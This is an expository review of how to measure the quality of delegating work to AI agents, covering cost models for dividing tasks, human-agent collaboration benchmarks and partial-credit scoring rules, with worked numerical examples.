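An evaluator who applies the cost formula to each subtask separately can misjudge a division of work, because subtasks may share briefing. In a second invented example, subtasks A and B each take the developer 30 minutes by hand. Including briefing, review and expected repairs, delegating A takes 35 minutes and delegating B takes 25. Judged separately, only B should be delegated, for a total of 55 minutes. But both subtasks need the same explanation of how the shop stores its orders, so delegating both saves 15 minutes of briefing and brings the total to 45.

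| Division | Total cost (minutes) | Gap to the best division |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 60 | 15 |
| Delegate A only | 65 | 20 |
| Delegate B only | 55 | 10 |
| Delegate both | 45 | 0 |

Delegating A by itself takes 35 minutes, and the developer could do it herself in 30. But once she has explained the order data for B, delegating A as well adds only 20 minutes. Delegating only B therefore takes 10 minutes longer than delegating both, even though it would get a perfect score if each subtask were scored separately.

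The last column gives a way to state delegation quality as a number. It is the gap between the expected cost of the division the person chose and the expected cost of the best one available to her:

$$\text{gap} = C(\text{chosen division}) - \min_{\text{available divisions}} C$$

A gap of zero is the best possible. The gap is calculated from what was expected when she chose, so bad luck does not widen it. A division includes the review depth for each delegated subtask. In the first illustration, the developer who skimmed the agent's code saved 21 minutes compared with writing it herself, but her gap was still 8 minutes. The number of available divisions grows quickly with the number of subtasks. If she can keep each subtask, delegate it with shallow review or delegate it with deep review, four subtasks give 81 divisions.

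Economists have worked out a similar effect for shared checking. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps in which a firm can let the AI run several steps in a row and have a person check only the last one. If the check fails, the AI starts the run again. One of their examples has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if the AI does this step alone |
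|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, it is best for the person to do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units. Giving all three to the AI as one run takes only 15.6 on average. The run succeeds about a quarter of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), but each attempt takes only 4 units to prompt the AI and check the end result, so the four attempts needed on average take less than the 25 units of doing the first step by hand. The AI gets the second step even though it is bad at it, because having the person do it would split the run and bring back the laborious check on the first step.

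The order of steps matters for the same reason. In another of their examples, four steps alternate between easy and hard for the AI, and doing them all by hand gives the lowest total, 28 units. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both under one check, and the total falls to about 24. Demirer and colleagues also found, using occupational task lists and records of AI use, that people are more likely to use AI for a step when they use it for the neighbouring ones. This fits their model, but it doesn't show that using AI for those steps was a good choice.

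Their result depends on one strong assumption, that the person checking the end of a run always notices failures. Suppose she catches only three quarters of them and sends those runs back for another attempt. In the three-step example, about 42% of the runs she accepts would then be faulty. The apparent cost would also fall from 15.6 units to 9, because she would stop sooner. With the same imperfect check, the step-by-step division would let through a fault less than 3% of the time, and it would be the better choice whenever a missed fault cost more than about 67 units. Checking the end of a long run may also take more time than checking one step, which Demirer and colleagues leave out for simplicity.

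### Splitting the task or handing it over whole

Developers who split their work have done better in at least one setting. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an agent in the code editor Cursor on 33 open issues (reported bugs or requested features) in projects they had contributed to before. Some gave the agent the whole issue at once. Others broke it into subtasks and handed over each one only when they were satisfied with the last. Overall, participants reached a change they were happy with on 16 of 29 issues, excluding four they dropped for outside reasons.

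Participants who handed over the whole issue succeeded on 38% of their issues, and those who split it succeeded on 83%. Splitting took more of the developer's attention, with an average of 11.0 prompts per issue compared with 7.0 for handing it over whole. Participants succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some of the code themselves, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none.

The 45-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the effect of splitting, because participants chose their own approach. Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and warn against generalising from so few issues. One participant who already knew Cursor said they trusted the agent alone with contained issues and guided it through the more tangled ones. If others did the same, the split issues were harder and the true benefit might be larger. But participants who split also gave the agent expert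 knowledge more often, in 64% of their requests for code against 47% for the others, so they may have known the code better. An issue counted as a success if the developer was satisfied at the end of the session, so the measure could miss hidden defects. The researchers did not compare times because participants thought aloud as they worked. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and current agents can finish whole issues far more often.

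Demirer and colleagues' example favours long runs with one check, while the developers in Cursor did better with many checks. These results are consistent if a checkpoint is judged by the work it prevents. Suppose the shop developer has the agent propose the spreadsheet's columns, then spends 3 minutes reviewing them before it writes any code. If there is a one-in-five chance that the columns are wrong, and discovering this at the end would mean 40 minutes of repairs, the review saves her 5 minutes on average (0.2 × 40 − 3). If the chance is one in twenty, the review adds a minute on average. Frequent checks are therefore worthwhile when an agent often makes early mistakes that are hard to fix later.

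### Which tasks are fit to hand over?

The right split depends on many quantities, so it would help to know which features of a task drive them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven task features: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality and subjectivity. Several correspond closely to terms in the cost formula.

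- Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome, so it sets $r$ and $d$ together.
- Criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, raises $L$. So does low reversibility, because nobody can recall an email once the agent has sent it.
- Contextuality is how much background the task needs and how sensitive that background is. More of it means a longer briefing, and it also brings a privacy risk that the formula does not price.
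- Complexity and uncertainty mostly lower $p$.

Their proposal emphasizes verifiability most, and would allow delegation only when someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a subtask is too subjective, expensive or complex to check, the delegator should keep splitting it until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test. This is attractive because, for example, a perfect one-minute test of the export code would cut the total time for delegating it from 31 minutes to 14.

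But the shop developer would soon reach the rule's limits. She can test whether the file contains the columns she asked for, but splitting the task further won't produce a test for whether customers should see the support staff's notes. Tomašev and colleagues accept that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to supply the values and give feedback along the way. Pieces that pass their own tests may also fail when combined. The framework is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment comparing it with simpler ways of delegating.

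Every split also adds briefing and checking. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a floor below which a short, predictable and unimportant task is better done directly than delegated. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found something similar when a strong language model handed coding work to a cheaper one and then inspected the result. In one comparison, delegation raised the cost of the strong model's usage from \$0.1293 to \$0.1856 and the time from 27.4 to 126.4 seconds, because briefing and inspecting used more of the strong model than writing the code did. People read much more slowly than language models, so the floor could well be higher when a person delegates, though the study did not test that.

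How easy a task is to check depends partly on the briefing. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared 64 coding-agent runs, some with an explicit written contract for the job and some without. Nearly every run succeeded, so the contract made no difference to success, but it gave reviewers better evidence and left them less unsure. When asked, the agents supplied kinds of evidence that they never offered unprompted. Runs with a contract processed about 13% more text and took 38% longer. The study used no human reviewers, so it is still a guess that a person would catch more faults with a contract. In the first illustration, each ten-point rise in the share of faults caught is worth 3.2 minutes, so the developer could spend up to about that much longer on the briefing to achieve it.

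### Which of the seven quantities can anyone observe?

An evaluator who wants to compute the gap for a real job needs all seven quantities, and most of them are out of sight.

| Quantity | What it takes to observe it |
|---|---|
| Briefing $b$ and review $r$ | A recording of the person at work |
| Repair $f$ | The same recording, but only when review catches a fault |
| Time by hand $h$ | Similar tasks that someone did without the agent |
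| Chance of sound work $p$ | Many runs on similar tasks, with a reliable verdict on each |
| Share of faults caught $d$ | Work whose faults the evaluator already knows |
| Later cost $L$ | Follow-up until the defects surface, and a way to trace the costs back |

Briefing time and review time are the easiest quantities to record, but a hasty person can shrink both. Someone who briefs badly and barely reviews will look efficient on a recording, and the consequences will appear in $f$ and $L$, which are harder to observe.

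With the right data, some of the hidden terms can be worked out from the others. Huang and colleagues did this for one clinician in a set of chest X-ray readings. The clinician diagnosed 38 cases alone and the same cases with the AI's output in view, at least two weeks apart. Alone, the clinician was fully right on 44.7% of cases. The AI alone was right on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. If the clinician started from the AI's answer, the improvement from 36.8% to 39.5% must have come from catching some of its errors and then diagnosing those cases at the usual rate:

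$$\frac{0.395 - 0.368}{(1 - 0.368) \times 0.447} \approx 0.093$$

The clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Checking, estimated the same way, took roughly 62% as long as a diagnosis from scratch, which is a lot of time for catching so few errors. In this case delegation was faster but less accurate than working alone.

The estimate is fragile because it rests on an improvement of one case, 15 right instead of 14. One more correct case would have doubled the estimated share of errors caught. The estimate also assumes that the clinician started from the AI's answer every time, but the clinician may have read some X-rays independently and used the AI as a second opinion. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test.

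The method depends on clinicians remembering little of an X-ray when they read it again two weeks later. A developer who has spent two days building an export feature with an agent will remember that work if she builds it again by hand, so her time without the agent has to be estimated from other people or other tasks.

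## What do benchmarks of collaboration and delegation measure?

Unlike a person, a language model can restart the same task from scratch as often as a researcher likes, so benchmarks in which one model delegates to others can compare several ways of dividing the same work. Benchmarks that pair people with agents usually observe only one division per session, and they score both the result and how well the people and agents worked together.

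### Scoring teamwork between a person and an agent

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared workspace where a person and an agent plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. Either can edit the shared document or send a message at any time, and the system alerts the agent when the document changes or a message arrives. Travel planners and data analysts who tried this and a version with enforced turns preferred the version without turns 70% of the time.

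The researchers score outcome and process separately. For the outcome, they record the delivery rate (how often a team finishes within a step limit) and the quality of the finished work, scored from 0 to 1. For the process, they collect satisfaction ratings from 1 to 5 and measure how evenly the two sides steered the work.

In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the user and holds information that the agent has to ask for, such as travel preferences. The table compares travel plans made by agents working alone with plans made by agents that worked with the simulated user and decided before each move whether to act, send a message or wait. Multiplying delivery by quality gives an unfinished plan a score of zero.

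| Model | Alone: delivery | Alone: quality | Alone: product | With user: delivery | With user: quality | With user: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.873 | 0.591 | 0.52 | 0.735 | 0.667 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.980 | 0.615 | 0.60 | 0.853 | 0.703 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.990 | 0.577 | 0.57 | 0.941 | 0.682 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.646 | 0.48 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.50 |

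Working with the user raised the quality of finished plans for every model, but the user-model teams finished fewer plans. When quality and completion are counted together, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained much, and GPT-4o did slightly worse.

The researchers also had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. Every team finished. Users preferred the joint result to an autonomous agent's in 86% of travel plans, 74% of table analyses and 66% of related-work sections. The autonomous agent received only the opening request, while the agent working with a person could also learn what that person wanted along the way. These preferences show that the person's input was useful, but not whether it was worth the person's time. The researchers did not compare the results with what people could do alone.

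The measure closest to the division of work is initiative entropy. A language model marks the messages that steer the task, and if $p$ is the person's share of them, the entropy is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ is 1 when both sides steer equally and 0 when one side does all the steering. It is 0.47 whether the shop developer or the agent sends nine of the ten steering messages, so it cannot distinguish a developer who dictates every step from one who leaves nearly everything to the agent. Neither arrangement is wrong in itself. People were happiest with table analysis (4.06 out of 5), where the agent did most of the work and they mainly asked new questions.

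Newer benchmarks also score collaboration separately. *RealCLI* (2026), which tests agents that work through a command line, multiplies the task success rate by a collaboration score, so an agent that finishes its tasks but ignores warnings or feedback scores poorly. But a success rate of 0.8 and a collaboration score of 0.5 give 0.4 whether or not the agent collaborated well on the tasks it completed. *Kolab* (2026) uses a model to predict, from video recordings of professionals working with an agent, how satisfied the person was with each step. Satisfaction doesn't show whether delegating saved time, since a person can be satisfied with a step that she would have finished sooner herself.

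### Does more effort from the user pay off?

In *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* (now titled *Completion ≠ Collaboration*), Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose collaborative effort scaling, which plots an agent's usefulness against the effort the user puts in. With a good agent, usefulness keeps rising as the user contributes more, and the user does not give up before reaching high usefulness.

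They summarise the curve with three numbers. Overall utility is the best score that the work reached in any round, averaged over tasks. Usability drop is what a user loses by quitting after a set number of rounds without progress, compared with carrying on to the end. Refinement gain is the improvement on the first draft:

$$\text{refinement gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_k U_k^{(i)} - U_{k'_i}^{(i)}\right)$$

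Here $U_k^{(i)}$ is the score of task $i$ after round $k$, and $k'_i$ is the round that produced the first draft.

Shen and colleagues compared plan quality with user effort, counted in rounds, on Collaborative Gym's travel task, with GPT-4o playing the user. Scores levelled off after about five rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest relative refinement gain, 13.6%, but only because its first drafts were poor. Its average score rose from 0.396 on the first draft to a best of 0.450, while the same model working alone scored 0.572. Adding a planning step raised its best score to 0.687. For Claude Sonnet 4, the planning step left the best score unchanged at 0.68, but a user who quit early would have lost 0.232, compared with 0.138 without the planning step.

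Because the formula takes the best round, refinement gain can never be negative. It was positive in all eight combinations of model and method, yet in five of them the final plan was on average slightly worse than the first draft. To get this gain, a real user would need to notice which draft was best and go back to it.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* reports that, across 1,482 Collaborative Gym sessions, adding relevant simulated collaborators could lower performance when the team had no structure for coordinating their contributions.

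The effort curve could help the shop developer decide when to stop refining, but it counts every round equally. A round spent choosing the columns counts as much as one spent correcting a heading, so the curve cannot show whether she put her effort into the parts she should have kept for herself.

### Separating the person's skill from the agent's

An agent that happens to get capable partners will look better than it is. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSkill*, try to separate the two contributions. They had 93 US freelancers do professional tasks, many of them from GDPval, in 386 sessions with randomly assigned agents. Two AI graders scored each result out of 100, and the rating model treats the score as a sum:

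$$y = s_A + s_H + \varepsilon$$

Here $s_A$ is the agent's skill, $s_H$ is the person's skill and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Suppose Ana scores 80 with agent X and 70 with agent Y, and Ben scores 65 with X. Ignoring random error, the model estimates that X's skill is ten points higher than Y's and Ana's is fifteen points higher than Ben's, so it predicts that Ben would score 55 with Y. In practice, the model starts with an uncertain estimate of every skill. After each session, it updates the estimates for the person and the agent, changing the less certain one more. An agent's published rating is its estimated skill minus three standard deviations, which lowers the ratings of agents with few sessions.

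Of the three agents that ran in a terminal, Claude Code had the highest rating at 74.8, followed by Codex (71.3) and Gemini CLI (69.6). The order reversed when they worked alone on the same tasks, with Gemini CLI at 79.4, Codex at 78.0 and Claude Code at 77.2. Claude Cowork, which runs the same model as Claude Code behind a graphical interface, had the highest rating overall at 76.7. So an agent's results when working alone may be a poor guide to which agent a person should use.

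The rankings are less certain than the model's estimated probabilities suggest. The estimated probability that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code is above 99.9%, but when the researchers resampled their sessions 10,000 times, Claude Cowork came first in only 71% of the samples.

Teams whose human member was in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the agent working alone 74% of the time, compared with 27% for the bottom quarter. Part of this gap arises because the researchers estimated each person's skill from the same sessions, so a session that went well raised both the person's estimated skill and their team's win rate.

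The number of messages a person sent did not predict their score ($r = 0.05$), but the number of skilled behaviours identified in the interaction logs did, though weakly ($r = 0.26$). After taking part, people with below-median skill rated their trust in agents about one point higher on the survey scale, compared with 0.16 for the others. The people who benefited least from agents may therefore have become more willing to delegate to them, although the study did not track what they delegated afterwards.

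A person with a high $s_H$ tends to get good results with agents but may not divide the work well. The score leaves out the person's time, so a freelancer who spends four hours polishing a report can outrank one who produces nearly the same report in twenty minutes. Because the model only adds the two skills, it can't represent someone who knows exactly what to hand to one agent but misjudges another. Stanford SALT Lab's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration* page offers the recorded sessions and the rating code, so other researchers can test for such effects.

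### How DecisionBench computes its ceiling

In Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, the delegator is itself a language model. Eleven models took turns leading on questions that require tools (GAIA), customer-service conversations (τ-bench) and sequences of function calls (BFCL). The lead could hand a subtask to any of the other ten, which saw only the lead's description of it. The researchers estimated how well perfect delegation would have done in four steps:

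1. On a fifth of the tasks, they recorded how often each model succeeded on tasks involving each of seven skills, such as finding information or calculating.
2. They took the remaining tasks, which each lead had attempted with only a list of the other models' names, and used fixed rules to identify the main skill in each.
3. They supposed that the lead had handed the whole task to the model with the best record on that skill, and that this model would succeed at its recorded rate.
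4. They averaged the results over tasks and lead models.

| Tasks | Measured success | Estimated ceiling | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 40.7% | 67.5% | 26.9 |
| τ-bench | 69.5% | 84.8% | 15.3 |
| BFCL | 53.6% | 84.9% | 31.3 |

Most of this gap comes from weak lead models. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17% on GAIA but has a ceiling of 80%, which it would reach by passing every question to a stronger model. The ceiling therefore mostly measures how much better the best-suited model is than the lead model, and gives little information about how to divide a task between them.

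It is also not a strict upper limit, because choosing a different model for each step could beat it, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. But picking the model with the best record exaggerates how good that model is when the records are short, and one model's record on one skill covered only 11 tasks. If ten models each had a true success rate of 70% and tried 11 tasks, the best record among them would average about 90%.

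*DecisionBench* also records which model the lead chose. Routing fidelity is the share of hand-offs that went to the model with the best record on the skill involved. It was 14.2% when leads saw only names, close to the 10% expected from random choice, and 29.5% when they could look up each model's record. Success rates barely changed, partly because the leads seldom delegated. Even on GAIA, where they delegated most, leads that saw only names made about four hand-offs per ten tasks. Routing fidelity measures the choice of recipient, which the success rate misses, but not whether the lead delegated when it should have. A lead that hands over one subtask in a hundred, to the right model, scores 100% even if it should have delegated many others.

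### Comparing a model's choices with a reference plan

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents choose correctly between delegating and working alone. Each of its 166 office and research tasks has a reference plan that lists which subtasks to hand to subagents and when. For 77 of the tasks, the plan is for the main agent to work alone. The under-delegation rate is the share of the other 89 tasks on which the main agent delegated nothing, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 on which it delegated anyway. An F1 score compares the subtasks the agent handed over with those in the plan, combining the share of its hand-offs that were in the plan with the share of planned hand-offs that it made.

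These rates are only as good as the plans. The annotators aimed to run as much as possible in parallel and to keep bulky searches away from the main agent. To test the plans, the researchers gave them to one model in its instructions. It followed them closely, with an F1 of 92.5%, and they compared its results with those of the same model working alone. *MS-Eval* reports each comparison as a share in which 50% means no difference. For cost, the share is

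$$U_c = \frac{\text{cost alone}}{\text{cost alone} + \text{cost with delegation}}$$

The model's $U_c$ was 23.6%, so following the plans cost about 3.2 times as much. Its success rate was almost unchanged, and it needed about 13% fewer "critical steps", the measure of efficiency. Someone who cares mainly about money would do better to ignore these plans, so "under-delegation" relative to them may be the right choice.

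Kimi K3 delegated nothing on about half of the tasks where the plan called for delegation, but it was the only model to improve on working alone in success, steps and cost together. Its overall score, which multiplies F1 by the average of the three shares, was still lower than those of models that gained less from delegating, because its agreement with the plans was low. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated on 93.5% of the tasks where the plan called for no delegation, and did worse than working alone on all three measures.

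The researchers also compared each run in which the model could delegate with the same model's run alone, and found 625 cases that went better with delegation available and 703 that went worse. In 559 of these 1,328 cases (about 42%), the main agent had not delegated anything, so the difference came from chance or from the changed instructions. An evaluator who compares single runs could therefore easily mistake luck for an effect of delegation. When the main agent did delegate, faults that it accepted from subagents caused over half of the cases in which a success became a failure.

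One way to isolate the effect of splitting work among agents is to give a single agent the same extra planning and review that a team gets. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested a single agent that planned each turn and reviewed its own draft, which increased its output about fivefold. In one setting, this agent did at least as well as an ordinary single agent while the team did worse, which suggests that dividing the work caused the team's worse performance. However, the team's planner lacked the tools' technical descriptions, which may have been the cause instead.

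### Labelling subtasks from past runs

Arya and Jain (2026), in *Partial Routing*, avoid writing reference plans by hand. They have an expensive lead model and a cheap worker model complete the same tasks alone. One language model sorts the steps of these runs into recurring subtasks, and another scores how well each model did each one. For every subtask, they calculate the share of the cost that the worker would save and a risk, which is half the average drop in quality plus half the worst drop. Then they combine the two:

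$$D = \delta \times \text{saving} - (1-\delta) \times \text{risk}$$

The user sets $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with higher values favouring savings. The label is "delegate" if $D$ is at least 0.15, "keep" if it is −0.15 or less, and "conditional" in between, which leaves the choice to the lead model. Planning always stays with the lead. These are some of the labels for building web applications:

| Subtask | Lead's quality (of 10) | Worker's quality (of 10) | Saving | $\delta$ = 0.10 | $\delta$ = 0.40 | $\delta$ = 0.75 |
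|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup and styling | 7.2 | 7.2 | 91% | Conditional | Delegate | Delegate |
| Backend logic | 7.1 | 5.2 | 77% | Keep | Conditional | Delegate |
| Verification | 6.4 | 4.4 | 61% | Keep | Conditional | Delegate |
| Planning | 8.2 | 6.4 | 87% | Keep | Keep | Keep |

For backend logic, the average drop is 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the worst drop were 0.4, the risk would be 0.295, and $D$ at $\delta = 0.40$ would be 0.4 × 0.77 − 0.6 × 0.295 = 0.13, slightly too low for "delegate".

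Arya and Jain tested the labels on ten new web applications, three times each, and on 23 new command-line tasks, twice each.

| Arrangement | Web score | Web cost | Command-line pass rate | Command-line cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead alone | 70.2 | \$0.83 | 54.3% | \$1.17 |
| Lead alone, with the list of subtasks | 68.9 | \$0.50 | 58.7% | \$0.99 |
| Lead delegates without labels | 75.6 | \$0.59 | 54.3% | \$1.07 |
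| Labels at $\delta$ = 0.10 | 65.4 | \$0.60 | 54.3% | \$0.98 |
| Labels at $\delta$ = 0.75 | 78.5 | \$0.67 | 60.9% | \$1.19 |

This comes closer than the other benchmarks to measuring whether a split was right, because the same tasks ran under several arrangements and the costs include the lead's own briefing and checking. The best results came at $\delta = 0.75$, but at that setting the quality scores have no effect on the labels. Even if the worker's verification were worthless, with a risk of 1, $D$ would be 0.75 × 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.21, and the label would still be "delegate". The other subtasks all have larger savings, so they would be labeled "delegate" too. The best-performing guidance was therefore to delegate nearly everything except planning and wrapping up, and the experiment provides little evidence that the subtask scores identify the right work to hand over.

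The gains are also uncertain. On the command-line tasks, using the labels at $\delta = 0.75$ produced three more successes in 46 runs than the lead alone, and just giving the lead the list of subtasks accounted for two of them. On the web applications, having a stronger lead, GPT-6.1 Sol, delegate to a cheap worker cut the cost by 63% but lowered the score by 5.2 points compared with the lead alone.

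In the main web test, the lead model produced better applications by handing subtasks to a worse model than by working alone. Scores from solo runs cannot explain this, so the benefit must come from how the two models' work combined. Perhaps the lead made better decisions when its record of the task was shorter. How far a division of the task falls short of the best one available depends on such effects, so an evaluator has to run whole divisions to measure the gap.

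### What carries over to people?

A simulated user is a poor stand-in for someone deciding what to delegate. In *CollabSkill*, Shao and colleagues cite research showing that language models playing users are too cooperative and rarely show realistic frustration. In Collaborative Gym, agents made similar kinds of mistakes with simulated and real users (rank correlation 0.80), but real users made sure every task was finished. The simulated user also starts with a list of requirements, whereas the shop developer may not realise that the columns matter until she sees private notes in the file.

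People also differ in what they use an agent for. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* explores unfamiliar code with the agent, refines the task with it, and then hands over the resulting plan. Benchmarks that start from a complete task description skip most of that work, so they can't measure whether she was right to share the early stages and delegate the last one.

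Most of the tasks are short. In *DecisionBench*, average times ranged from about 20 seconds to three and a half minutes, and *MS-Eval* allowed an agent at most two hours. Tasks this short give the lead little chance to lose track of earlier decisions or to take a subtask back after half a day.

Studies of people can't use reruns, so they have to allow for differences between participants, as *CollabSkill* does. Models can be rerun, but this costs money. Gao and colleagues spent \$8,824 running each model only once per task in each condition.

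None of these benchmarks tracks what happens to the work after scoring. The web applications in *Partial Routing* start from an empty folder, and nobody has to maintain them. A fault that the tests miss therefore carries no penalty, which favours delegating more and checking less, just as measuring time only until acceptance did in the shop developer's case.

*MS-Eval* and *Partial Routing* measure the cost of a division by the computing it uses, while a person who delegates spends mostly her own time. If the expensive reference plans in *MS-Eval* saved her ten minutes of waiting that she couldn't use for anything else, a few extra dollars of computing could be worth paying, and a division that the benchmark scores as wasteful would be right for her. If she had to read reports from nine subagents to save those ten minutes, it would probably be wrong for her.

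## How much credit should partly finished work receive?

The cost formula for delegating a subtask treats the agent's work as either sound or faulty, but agents often return work that is partly correct. Suppose the shop developer gets back export code that produces the right columns and the right totals for most customers, but adds up orders in a second currency as if they were in the first. Benchmark designers use rules that would score this code anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

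### Six scores for the same code

The simplest rule is all-or-nothing. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects, gives credit only if a change passes the tests. Maintainers deciding whether to merge a change also face a yes-or-no choice. But the rule works badly for long tasks, because an agent that finishes most subtasks and misses a final check gets the same zero as one that makes no progress. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, dropped the rule for this reason.

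A second approach gives points for intermediate milestones. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, simulated a software company and split each of its 175 tasks into checkpoints worth a set number of points. A task's score is

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times F$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it did not. In one of their examples, an agent moved a project's unfinished issues to the next work period (2 of 2 points), notified the people responsible (1 of 1) and downloaded the code, but failed to measure how much of it the tests covered (1 of 2). It never produced the report that made up the last 3 points. It earned 4 of 8 points and scored 0.25. With 7 of the 8 points it would have scored 0.44, so the last point is worth more than all the others together.

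The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The scoring formula implies that it earned about 48% of all points and about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, used a tree of requirements instead. They asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and wrote a rubric for each with one of the paper's authors. The top of the tree is the paper's main contributions, which split into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics end in 8,316 such requirements. A language model marks each of these 1 or 0, and every requirement above them gets the weighted average of those directly below it:

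$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

An average lets an agent make up for one serious fault with many small successes. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 changes to large code bases, limit this with two further kinds of rule. If the work fails a blocker, its score cannot rise above a cap, such as 0.60. If it fails a gate, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, it scores zero. With $c_i$ for the score on criterion $i$, weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and a cap $\kappa$, the score is

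$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if a gate fails} \\ \min\left(\sum_i w_i c_i,\ \kappa\right) & \text{if a blocker fails} \\ \sum_i w_i c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To apply these rules to the export code, suppose its ten points are 3 for the right columns, 3 for correct totals in the main currency, 2 for correct totals in the second currency, 1 for a file that opens in common spreadsheet programs and 1 for a fast download. The code misses only the second-currency totals. For the tree, suppose the file's contents count three times as much as its delivery, and the requirements within each branch count equally. The contents branch scores 2/3 and the delivery branch 1, so the tree score is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

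| Scoring rule | Score for the export code |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 |
| Points, with second-currency totals as a gate | 0 |
| Points, with half the credit kept for full completion | 0.40 |
| Points, with second-currency totals as a blocker capped at 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weighted tree | 0.75 |
| Points alone | 0.80 |

*PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on slide editing, describes an attempt that earns partial credit under its own scoring rule but zero under another benchmark's. The other rule gives no credit if an attempt fails any critical item.

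Partial credit is useful for comparing models. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so an all-or-nothing score would barely separate them. With partial credit, their average scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. But someone deciding whether to delegate should consider both the average score and the full-credit rate, because any of these four models would leave her something to fix at least 96% of the time. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, reports both numbers. In one setting, Gemini had an average score of 0.513 and fully passed 38.5% of its attempts.

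Finer scoring also needs more judgements, and some of them are unreliable. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests agents on phone tasks, one of the AI graders tested gave an average rubric score of 0.83, while people gave 0.70. Vrdoljak and colleagues limit AI judgement to under 1% of their benchmark's total weight. Starace and colleagues relied more on AI judgement because grading one replication by hand took tens of hours. Their AI grader had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert gradings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

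### A score is not a saving

The earlier figures for the export code still apply, with 60 minutes to write it by hand, 5 for the briefing and 10 for a deep review. Here the developer finds the currency fault during the deep review. How much time the developer has saved depends on how the agent built the rest.

In one version, the code keeps each order's currency alongside its amount, and only the conversion is missing. She adds it in 6 minutes, 10% of the time the whole job takes by hand. The job takes her 21 minutes in total, so she saves 39. In another version, the code discards the currency when it first reads the orders, and the rest of the code assumes a single currency. She has to rebuild most of it, which takes 54 minutes, or 90% of the time by hand. The job takes 69 minutes in total, 9 more than doing it by hand.

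Both versions score 0.80 because they pass and fail the same checks. In the cost formula they differ only in the repair time $f$, which the rules in the table don't measure. With these figures, delegating saves time whenever the repair takes less than 45 minutes, whatever the score. So an agent that gets every total wrong because of one mistyped line could save her more time than the agent that discarded the currency.

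Rubric weights don't solve this, because they usually don't measure labour. Starace and colleagues say that their weights reflect a requirement's importance, not necessarily how difficult it is to implement. Xu and colleagues also assign points mainly by importance, but in one task they gave 3 of the 6 points to the hardest step, building a database from its source code, because it required a workaround. An agent that only downloaded and built the code would earn 67% of the points without starting the database, which was the purpose of the task.

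Some points also come much faster than others. Starace and colleagues followed OpenAI's o1 for 36 hours and compared it with machine-learning PhDs working on the same papers. The model was ahead at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours. On three papers, the best human attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model seems to have quickly earned the points that came from writing a lot of code, but couldn't earn the rest. Someone taking over at that stage would still have the slow part of the job to do.

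Partly finished work can also look closer to completion if nobody has run it. With the same setup, o1 scored 43.4% when the grader only read its code, and 24.4% when the code also had to run and reproduce the papers' results. The two scores were only moderately correlated ($r = 0.48$), so grading by reading alone gives a weak indication of which replications would work when run.

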